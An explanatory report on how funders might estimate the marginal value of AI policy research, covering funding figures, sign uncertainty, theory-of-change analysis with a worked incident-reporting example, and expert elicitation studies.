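# Estimating the marginal value of AI policy research under deep uncertainty

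## What the next dollar for AI policy research buys, and why it is hard to tell

AI policy research studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers analyze which harms are plausible, how soon they could arrive, and what chain of events could lead to them. In policy design, lawyers, economists and engineers turn a loose idea, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, into a rule with definitions, thresholds and penalties. Researchers also produce evidence that regulators need but can seldom gather alone, such as tests of what a given model can do.

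Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, invited work in six areas in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, open until January 2026: technical AI governance (such as model evaluations or security standards for developers), policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis with threat modelling. The research also varies in what it produces. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists grants to two American think tanks, the Center for New American Security and RAND, to study chips that enforce rules in hardware and ways to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another grantee, a research centre at Georgetown University, compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers.

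A funder deciding where to give another million dollars wants to know how much good it would do. This is hard to estimate in AI policy because the effects may take years to appear, dozens of other people influence them, and a policy that works as intended may still make the world more dangerous.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and strengthening organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

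Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, tracks the rest of the field. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and are in millions of dollars as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
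| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, first round | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about 15 | about 40 |
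| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and the $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own statement because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds. Some money may appear in more than one row.

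The bulletin's sums cover AI safety as a whole, and it does not report the share that goes to policy research. Technical safety research alone received $157 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Other funders start from concerns about work, democracy and rights. Ten American foundations, including Ford and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their first pooled grants were much smaller. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call. In Europe, a group of foundations has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million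 to redirect AI*.

AI companies also fund policy research. Google's charitable arm added $15 million to a fund for think tanks and universities in April 2026, as its head, Maggie Johnson, announced in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (2026). That August, OpenAI split $1 million among 14 projects, or about $71,000 in cash each, and added up to $1 million in credits, according to *PPI in Semafor* (2026). The Progressive Policy Institute, which published that piece, is one of the recipients.

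### Outputs, outcomes and impact

Suppose a think tank receives $1 million to work on mandatory incident reporting, a rule under which AI developers must tell a regulator about serious accidents and near misses. The think tank's report is an *output*. An *outcome* is a resulting change in what other people do, such as a legislature adopting the rule or a company changing its practice. The *impact* is the effect of that change on the world, in this case fewer or smaller accidents because a regulator spotted a pattern in time. A *theory of change* is an explicit account of these steps and the assumptions behind each. Mandatory reporting is an *intermediate goal*, a concrete aim that people pursue because reaching it should lower a larger risk.

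An evaluator can count outputs in an afternoon, but outcomes take years to appear, and the impact that most of the funders in the table care about is largely the prevention of disasters.

Research may have contributed little even to a visible outcome that followed it. Its *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a civil servant was already drafting the reporting rule that a think tank recommended, the think tank may have brought the rule forward by six months, and its counterfactual impact is the good the rule did in those six months. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, opened its 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with the report on Soviet nuclear weapons that preceded the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. He mentions in a footnote that the senators and their staff were already working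 on a similar scheme.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

*Marginal value* is the extra good that the next dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average good per dollar so far. Suppose an institute's first million dollars paid for an analysis that legislators used, worth 90 units of good on an arbitrary scale. The second million paid for useful follow-up, worth 45, and the third for a series of conferences, worth 15. The average is 50 units per million, but a fourth million would pay for more conferences and add perhaps 5. A younger group has spent one million, for 25 units, and would use the next to write a legal draft that nobody has yet produced, worth 30. A donor who chose by past good per dollar would fund the institute and get 5 units instead of 30.

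Marginal value can also rise. Coefficient Giving reported that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, set up an organisation. Those grants were far above the *funding bar*, the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which a funder will make a grant.

In principle, a funder who wants to do the most good should keep moving money to areas with higher marginal value until the next dollar does about as much good everywhere. Coefficient Giving describes its historical approach this way. A funder following this rule may turn away groups it admires. After Muehlhauser published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who has at times evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser would not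 discuss particular groups, but he listed reasons why a group that performs well can still have a funding gap. One was that it could spend more in ways that do some good but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment).

The value of a dollar also depends on who gives it. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could typically point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Part of the gap comes from policy work, where a right-of-centre group benefits from having identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. Many grantees also want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors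 when it gave this range and showed no calculation for it, so the direction of the claim is more credible than its size.

### When reaching the goal might do harm

The analysis so far has assumed that a grant does some good or none. Muehlhauser's main worry in 2020 was *sign uncertainty*, or not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour AI development in states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and, with it, more cooperative politics, or it might leave too little time to build safeguards.

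Open Philanthropy published his arithmetic on what such doubts cost. A $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now let 20 points of the "nothing" become a chance of serious harm, minus 100 units, and leave the chance of success alone:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

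The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit, for example, would make the grant in the first case but not the second. Muehlhauser concluded that "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures to get a few large successes, can tolerate more failures that do nothing than failures that do harm.

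His example generalizes to a chance *p* of gaining 100 units and a chance *q* of losing 100. The expected benefit is 100 × (*p* − *q*) units, so a $1 million grant costs $10,000 ÷ (*p* − *q*) per expected unit. With *p* fixed at 0.4, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.3 increases that cost from about $33,000 to $100,000. If *q* is also 0.4, the expected benefit is zero and the cost per unit is undefined.

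That steepness would matter less if people could agree on *q*. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player, by contrast, knows the odds. Two specialists may both give a reporting rule a 40% chance of doing great good, while one puts the chance of great harm at 10% and the other at 40%. The first would consider the grant a fair purchase, but the second would consider it worth nothing, and there are too few past cases to show who is right. They may also disagree about whether a result such as slower AI progress is a benefit.

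One person's estimate can also change from positive to negative. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner, but said more analysis could change his mind back.

### What has limited the spending

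In 2021 Muehlhauser gave three reasons why Open Philanthropy had struggled to spend on AI governance as fast as it wished. Few people shared its concern with the very long-run effects of AI, fewer still had the skills and experience to work on them, and there was very little agreement on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he reported disagreement even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, and he suspected that there was less agreement than a few years before. Research might have helped, but the questions were hard to delegate because capable outsiders who did not share the funder's long-run outlook would often answer a different question. Under those conditions more money does little, because there are too few suitable people and clear questions to spend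 it on.

By April 2023 Muehlhauser thought that much had changed. He listed 12 goals for American policy that he tentatively favoured, including licences for developing the most advanced models, safety testing with some independent evaluation, and incident reporting. He stressed that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could still do net harm. The views were his own, and he disclosed that he was an unpaid board member, without shares, of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would cover.

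The statements from 2026 instead point to a shortage of grantmakers. In March Coefficient Giving described the lack of talent and strategic clarity as a feature of its early years, and warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. In May Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants for the year and named the shortage of grantmakers as the bottleneck. He estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring one fewer usually meant that the money sat in an account for another year. In September Coefficient Giving again named staff time as the main constraint. The May and September statements were also recruitment notices, which is a reason for some caution, although the spending figures are consistent with them.

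Doubts about direction have persisted more than the shortage of projects has. Coefficient Giving said in its March letter that it had no single theory of change for AI and was backing work that seemed good across many possible futures. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), likewise found that some proposals look excellent at first but fail when he traces their effects through a detailed scenario. He called near-term AI policy confusing, with the exception of two recommendations.

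A funder who has to choose anyway can draw on several kinds of evidence, which suit different questions:

- Theory-of-change analysis: which steps have to hold between a paper and a changed rule, and which of them is weakest?
- Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing numerical judgments from specialists: how much would reaching a given goal reduce the risk, and how far do informed people disagree?
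- Retrospective case studies: did earlier research change a decision, and would the decision have come anyway?
- Field experiments: do officials who receive research act differently from similar officials who do not?
- Citation data: who picked the work up?
- Value-of-information calculation: could any possible finding change the decision, and how much would the better decision be worth?

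## Theory-of-change analysis: the steps from a paper to an outcome

A funder can use a theory of change to turn "this paper will make AI safer" into a series of claims that somebody could check one at a time. Evaluators also call a theory of change a logic model, a results chain or an impact pathway, according to BetterEvaluation's *Describe the theory of change*, a guide for managers who commission evaluations.

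### Building the chain

An analyst assessing a grant to design an incident-reporting rule for a country that has none works backward from the goal of fewer and smaller AI accidents, asking at each step what must happen just before. Accidents fall if companies fix faults that a regulator has noticed across several reports. The regulator notices them if companies send honest and comparable reports, which they will do if a law requires it and somebody enforces the law. For the law to exist, officials must write the rule into a bill and legislators must pass it. The officials can use the research if it gives them a text that fits the country's existing law. Analysts who start from the research instead can easily draw arrows from it to "informed policymakers" and then to "better policy" without noticing that they haven't specified who must do what.

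The Agile Initiative, an Oxford programme that runs short projects for environmental policymakers, says in *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) that research teams find outcomes the hardest part of a theory of change to state. It advises teams to ask what they want people to do after reading the paper or attending the workshop.

A common complaint about policy papers is that nobody has decided who should read them, so a theory of change should name a person or an office. Thornton, Cramer and colleagues drew this lesson in *Theories of Change for Transformation* from an agricultural research programme on climate change that ran until 2021. They argue that a plan is more likely to work if it names a major supplier, or even a unit within it, than if it lists "the private sector" as a partner. In South Asia, the programme increased the uptake of crop insurance by working directly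 with one large insurer on payout rules. In the incident-reporting case, the plan might replace "policymakers" with the four lawyers in the digital ministry who will draft a bill next spring.

The analyst then explains why those lawyers would act differently. BetterEvaluation separates the *change theory*, which describes how people come to change, from the *action theory*, which describes what the project does to trigger that change. People may change because their incentives or social norms shift, because they gain a skill, or because an obstacle disappears. A ready-made draft helps lawyers who want a rule but lack the time or technical vocabulary to write one. If their minister opposes the rule, a better draft won't remove that obstacle.

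Each link also rests on assumptions, and needs a sign that would show early on that it is failing. For the invented grant they might look like this:

| Link | Who must act | Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grantee writes a usable draft | The grantee's lawyers and engineers | One definition of "incident" can cover many kinds of AI system | Outside lawyers disagree on which of ten test cases the draft covers |
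| The draft reaches the drafters | The ministry's bill team | The team accepts text from outside | No meeting with the team within six months |
| The country adopts the rule because of the draft | The bill team, then legislators | The team would otherwise leave the rule out | The team already has its own version |
| The regulator enforces the rule | The regulator | Legislators pay for staff | No money for enforcement in the first budget |

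Theory-of-change analysis can expose a gap before anyone spends much money. ReDirect, a programme in Calgary, Canada, aimed to reduce violent ideology, but its original logic model included no activity that dealt with ideology. According to the systematic review *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, the evaluators Thompson and Leroux found this omission. They also found that outside agencies hesitated to refer people because the programme's goals were unclear.

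### Tracing possible harm

Analysts can also map the steps that lead to a bad result. The Agile Initiative recommends writing "theories of no change" and "theories of negative change", and health researchers call the second kind a *dark logic model*. The harm may be a paradoxical effect, in which a programme worsens what it tries to improve, or a harmful externality, in which it does harm elsewhere. *Locating and testing the healthy context paradox*, a paper on a trial in schools, uses this distinction to explain how an anti-bullying programme could help most pupils and leave those who are still bullied worse off.

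An incident-reporting rule could do harm in two ways. If each report exposes a company to a fine, its staff have a reason to stop looking for near misses, and the regulator may learn less than before. The collected reports would also show attackers how AI systems fail.

*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* describes how researchers planning a trial of volunteer alcohol advisers looked for such effects, using methods that Bonell and colleagues had recommended. They considered how agencies might interact in unintended ways, compared similar programmes, and consulted people who knew the local setting. For the reporting rule, the obvious comparison is aviation, where regulators have collected incident reports for decades.

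### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose the funder gives the grantee a 0.8 chance of writing a usable draft. The draft then has a 0.5 chance of reaching the drafters, a 0.1 chance of causing the country to adopt a rule it would not otherwise have adopted, and a 0.5 chance that the regulator enforces that rule. The chance that everything works is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or one in fifty.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.1 is low because it excludes cases where the bill team would have written such a rule without the grant. If the team has a 0.4 chance of including the rule after reading the draft, but would have written an equivalent one anyway in three-quarters of those cases, the chance that the draft made the difference is 0.1.

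The calculation can show where extra money would help most. Raising the chance of a usable draft from 0.8 to 0.85 increases the product from 0.02 to about 0.021, while raising the chance of adoption from 0.1 to 0.15 increases it to 0.03. If both improvements cost the same, funders should pay for a lawyer to work inside the ministry before they pay for another round of editing. However, the least likely step may also be the one that money can improve least, and the product doesn't account for that.

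Small disagreements about each link compound, so a sceptic who halves every probability gets 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.00125, one-sixteenth of the original 0.02. Additional routes to success raise the estimate. If the draft could also lead to an enforced rule in a neighbouring country, independently and with the same 0.02 chance, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, nearly double.

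### Where multiplying misleads

Links often depend on each other. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a serious accident puts AI at the top of the political agenda. After an accident, the draft has a 0.9 chance of reaching the drafters, a 0.4 chance of causing adoption and a 0.9 chance of enforcement. Without one, the figures are 0.4, 0.025 and 0.4. Averaged over the two situations, the links are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, exactly as before, but the overall chance is now

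0.8 × (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.025 × 0.4) ≈ 0.054.

That is nearly three times the 0.02 that came from multiplying the averages. Dependence can also lower the figure, for example if the accident makes officials eager to read the draft but also prompts the ministry to write its own rule at once, so they no longer need it. A second route also adds less than the simple sum suggests if both countries would act only after the same accident, because the two routes would then mostly succeed or fail together.

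The result also looks more precise than it is. If each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, with no probability above 1, the product could lie between 0.00125 and 0.2. The analyst also chooses the number of links. Splitting "reaches the drafters" into "an official forwards it" and "the team reads it" should not change the product, but an analyst who cautiously gives each new step 0.5 halves it.

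Many chains end when a government adopts a rule. The 0.02 includes enforcement too, but it is only the chance that an enforced rule exists, so the value of the grant also depends on what the rule does. If the rule would certainly do 1,000 units of good, the grant is worth 20 units. If the rule has a 60% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 500 units of harm, it is worth 400 units on average and the grant is worth 8. A grant can also have effects outside its chain. For example, the lawyer who wrote the unused draft may join the regulator three years later and write a better one.

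### Written answers or prepared people

That last possibility is central to Allan Dafoe's account in *AI Governance* (2020), written when he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In his account, research creates assets that people draw on later when making important decisions. An asset may be a technical solution, a shared view of a risk, a competent adviser or the credibility that gets the adviser a hearing. Under what he calls the product model, the value of research comes from written answers to specific questions, as in vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would be. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from what researchers learn, the reputation and contacts they gain, and the newcomers they train.

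Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value of technical AI safety research, though still less than half.

Dafoe argues mainly that nobody can write a workable plan many years ahead. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on Soviet-American bargaining, espionage, technical details and the quirks of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that having experts on hand who could adapt what they knew, and whom the people in power trusted, would have helped most. Even so, he thought the best way to develop such experts may be to insist on good written research, much as governments award science grants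 on merit while also hoping for a skilled workforce.

A funder choosing between the models needs to know how soon somebody will want a written answer. Dafoe accepted that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and needs a written solution, and a reporting rule for next spring's bill is that sort of problem. His 80% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, made while he was running an organisation that trained researchers. The field-building model is also hard to refute, because a grantee whose paper changed nothing can always say it built expertise. The model needs its own chain of steps, in which a fellow learns something, takes a job close to a decision, is listened to and gives better advice than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

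GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes both routes, analysis for decision-makers and training for people who may later work beside them. About 60% of its fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. This is evidence for the step from training to a job in the field, but it does not show how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025 and accepted fewer than one in 200, presumably those with the best prospects. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a fair comparison. If 45% of them also had such jobs a year later, for example, the fellowship would account for 15 of the 60 percentage points.

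### Having the text ready

Research can also enter the text of legislation, if a group has a specific proposal ready when politicians want one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described two such cases in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). It reported that one American bill, the Chip Security Act, used its research on verifying the location of AI chips, and that another, Stop Stealing our Chips, used its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls. IAPS also found its recommendations reflected in the federal government's AI Action Plan.

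These are stronger outcomes than a count of publications. However, IAPS's account ends at the text of the bills. Passage, enforcement and a fall in chip smuggling all come later, and IAPS does not discuss whether the bills' sponsors would have found similar ideas elsewhere. The whistleblower proposal may be the easier of the two to trace, because its mechanism is more distinctive than a general call for tighter controls.

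### Shaping standards, and a proposal for measuring it

Researchers also work on technical standards, documents in which experts agree on how to describe, test or manage a product. Companies usually adopt them voluntarily, but a regulator can make them compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with outside contributors and then submits to the private bodies that write standards. GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft, as a vice-chair, a European Union code of practice that sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties.

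*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), published by NIST, proposes a method for finding out whether developing AI standards does any good. The economist Julia Lane wrote it as a contractor, so it does not necessarily reflect NIST's views. Her theory of change starts with inputs such as experts' time and existing research. Committee work (the activities) turns these into a published standard (the output). Companies and others then adopt it (the main outcome), and the goals are faster innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI systems. A standards body controls these steps only as far as publication. Lane suggests tracking adoption through downloads, purchases, citations, surveys of likely users, and checks on whether published material matches what the standard prescribes.

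Lane would measure impact against what would have happened anyway. Suppose serious faults fell from 60 in the year before a testing standard to 40 in the year after at companies that adopted it, and from 60 to 45 at similar companies that did not. The standard prevented 5 faults, although the adopters' figures alone would suggest 20. Companies that volunteer for a standard probably differ from those that do not, so Lane recommends comparing changes over time rather than levels, and starting to collect data before the standard comes out. She also lists comparisons between cases just above and just below a cutoff, which would suit the GovAI fellowships.

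Lane acknowledges that nobody has yet applied this approach to any standards, including those for AI. The step from adoption to the goals has the least support. She writes that standards developed by consensus with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", which assumes what an evaluation should test. She cites theoretical work on how sharing ideas more quickly speeds up innovation, but elsewhere notes that governments can use standards to keep foreign products out. Evaluators also tend to rely on early outcomes because investments can take so long to pay off, most often 11 to 20 years in agricultural research. Lane hopes that the pace of AI will shorten the wait, but accepts that there will sometimes be too few cases or too many other influences for a full evaluation.

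### Testing the theories that institutes publish

Few AI policy institutes publish a chain as explicit as Lane's. The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, comes close in its *2025 Impact Report*. It starts from the view that people who make decisions about AI often understand it poorly. It expects research and training to improve their understanding, well-designed rules and organisations to push them to use that understanding, and their decisions to then do more good than harm. Gradient introduces most of these steps with the words "we believe".

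Gradient's figures mostly measure reach: 45 education sessions, more than 4,500 people, and a part in 80% of the AI guides for industry that the responsible government department published from 2019 to 2025. None of them measures whether participants understood more afterwards or decided differently. The theory also has a tension in it, because Gradient blames hasty decisions partly on competition and political pressure, which well-informed executives face too. Its work on rules and organisations addresses that pressure, but the training sessions do not.

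Gradient's strongest case is the AI adoption guidance it wrote with the government's National AI Centre. The guidance became the official advice on the government's website for businesses, and a national training body built it into its courses. This is a clear outcome, but we don't know whether businesses now use AI more safely.

The case of Australia's AI Safety Institute is harder to judge. Gradient had argued for one since July 2023, in four formal submissions and a joint paper, and in November 2025 the government announced it with $30 million over four years. Gradient credits many other organisations as well. A simpler possible explanation is that Australia was following its peers, since the network of such institutes already covered more than a dozen countries (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Strategy 2025-28*, 2025).

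That British institute has its own "theory of impact", which lists five areas where it hopes to make a difference: policy and law, professional practice, awareness, attitudes, and the capability of groups and institutions. The theory mentions regulators, the public sector and technology companies only as categories, and doesn't describe what failure would look like. It also doesn't explain how one change would lead to the next, so a funder has to work that out.

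*Reproducibility* (2025), an AI governance paper, presents a theory of change with a full sequence of steps. Policymakers require AI research, or at least the research behind policy, to be reproducible. The findings become more reliable, governance professionals understand the risks better and inform others, and effective policy follows. The weakness is that good policy at the last step depends on policymakers acting well at the first. The theory also assumes that unreliable findings are the main obstacle to good policy, but industry opposition or lack of time might matter more.

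Other institutes report mainly outputs and demand. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) leads its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) with more than 30 publications, a rise in fellowship applications from 638 to 6,089, and an average score of 9.6 from summer fellows asked whether they would recommend the programme. These figures show funders that LawAI is productive and popular, which helps them assess the first step from a paper to an outcome but gives them almost no evidence about the later ones.

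### Whether the method itself works

Thornton and colleagues describe an agricultural programme that gave theories of change an unusually long trial. It tried them on six new projects in 2013 and 2014 and soon extended them to its whole portfolio. Every year it scored projects, giving heavy weight to outcomes, and managers used the scores to decide which projects to stop. Thornton and colleagues found that most of the major benefits were in what project teams learned, and they judged that a robust evaluation of the method was still some way off. The work took time and money, which short projects may struggle to justify, and some partners found it a burden. For a small grant, a one-page theory of change that names the actors and the signs of failure may be enough.

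Any theory-of-change diagram has limits. BetterEvaluation recommends a simple linear chain only for fairly simple interventions, and the Agile Initiative acknowledges that its own tool leaves out feedback and shifting pathways. Both are common in policymaking, where ministers lose office and officials sometimes commission research to support a choice they have already made.

The method is good for finding weaknesses in a plan, such as an actor nobody has named, an activity that does not match the aim, or a regulator without staff. A funder cannot use it to estimate how likely success is. The 0.1 in the incident-reporting example has to come from elsewhere, for example from field experiments on how often officials adopt the findings they receive, or from the judgment of people who know the ministry.

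## Expert elicitation: what specialists say about interventions

In the incident-reporting example, somebody had to guess that the draft law had a one-in-ten chance of changing what the ministry did. Somebody would also have to guess how many accidents the finished rule would prevent. Expert elicitation can supply such judgments. Researchers have used four designs for AI policy, and each would lead to a different question about incident reporting:

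| Design | Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Do you agree that AI developers should report serious incidents? | Support for the rule |
| Delphi study | A similar question in several rounds, with the group's answers and reasons shown in between | Support, or an estimate, after specialists have seen each other's reasoning |
| Relative-value comparison | Would you rather have a one-point higher chance of this rule or another $1 million for a good grantmaker? | The value of one thing in units of another |
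| Conditional forecast | How likely is a major AI accident in 2028 if the rule exists, and if it does not? | The effect of the rule on the risk |

Only a relative-value comparison can give a marginal value directly, provided the question describes what the next dollar would buy. A conditional forecast estimates only the effect of a measure, so the funder still has to multiply that effect by how much a grant would raise the chance of the measure being adopted, then compare the result with the cost. Ratings of agreement, or of how bad a risk is, cannot be converted into a marginal value.

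### Agreement that a practice is good

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the results of a 2023 GovAI survey that asked specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 people approached, 51 responded, drawn from these companies, universities and civil society. They rated 50 practices from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Seven practices had 98% support, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other companies ranked tenth by average score.

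Respondents could endorse all 50 practices without giving anything up, and most came close to doing so. Their support also doesn't show how much work people have already done. If every large company already paid for outside audits, specialists would still agree that companies should have them, but another dollar spent arguing for audits would change very little. A practice with 60% support might be a better use of money if nobody has yet written a workable proposal for it. Lack of money may also not be the obstacle, for example where companies know how to adopt a practice but would lose business by doing so.

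In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, mass-casualty weapons, and bias. Incident reporting combined with the sharing of security information received the most agreement, from 70% to 91% depending on the risk. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible.

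These answers were conditional on the law requiring the measure, companies carrying it out well, and competent regulators overseeing them. In the theory of change for the reporting rule, adoption had a probability of 0.1 and enforcement 0.5. A specialist could therefore think that incident reporting works very well but that a grant to promote it would probably achieve nothing.

Uuk and colleagues also asked each specialist to choose a combination of up to ten measures. More than 40% included incident reporting, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The limit forces some choice, but it applies to the number of measures rather than their cost, so a cheap reporting form counts the same as an expensive audit programme.

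The earlier *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities, went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI. The plan matters because a goal that is essential to one plan may be useless or harmful to another. Rethink Priorities published the survey's design but shares a summary of the results only on request.

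Asking how respondents feel about funding a goal is closer to a grantmaker's decision than asking whether a practice is good. However, the survey defined a goal as less specific than a particular project, so a respondent could welcome funding for incident reporting but reject the proposal a grantmaker is considering. Respondents also reported how they felt about funding in general, and they may feel differently about the first $1 million than about the twentieth.

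### Delphi studies, and why ranking risks does not rank interventions

In a Delphi study, specialists answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior colleagues, and the extra rounds can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question. Organisers usually look for consensus or a group forecast, but in a *Policy Delphi* they look for the range of views and the assumptions behind them, because a policy question may have no single correct answer.

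Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of its two rounds. The specialists rated how desirable and how probable possible developments were. For example, 86% thought it desirable to have strong instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely.

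To estimate the marginal value of funding a goal, a funder would have to ask how much another $1 million of work would change its probability, which the gap does not show. A treaty with a 5% chance may stay at 5% whatever anyone spends, or it may be at 5% because nobody has drafted the text.

The second round covered ways to keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. Participants rated giving enforcement authorities enough resources highest, with 84% calling it important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last with 50%. The high rating for resources supports the worry in the reporting example that legislators might pass a rule and not pay for staff. Ojanen and colleagues had dropped questions that required a strict ranking because first-round participants said that many options deserved equal rank.

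*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT, is the largest recent Delphi study on AI. It drew 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

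Participants did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are, with no additional measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
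| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Racing has the lowest probability of the four under business as usual, but mitigation cuts it by more than half. That is a drop of nearly 10 percentage points, about as large as the one for dangerous capabilities. A funder who compared only the business-as-usual figures would rank racing last.

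The second column does not identify a good intervention either, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring participants on particular numbers, and they accept that participants may have imagined different packages of policies. They also point out that a larger risk has more room to fall, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that the risk is easy to reduce.

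Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and lowering that chance by one percentage point costs $100 million. Another has a 5% chance, and lowering it by one point costs $10 million. Each dollar spent on the second risk then reduces the chance of catastrophe ten times as much. Saeri and colleagues describe a common risk-management standard as advising spending in proportion to the size of each risk. A funder who did that would give the first risk four times as much money as the second.

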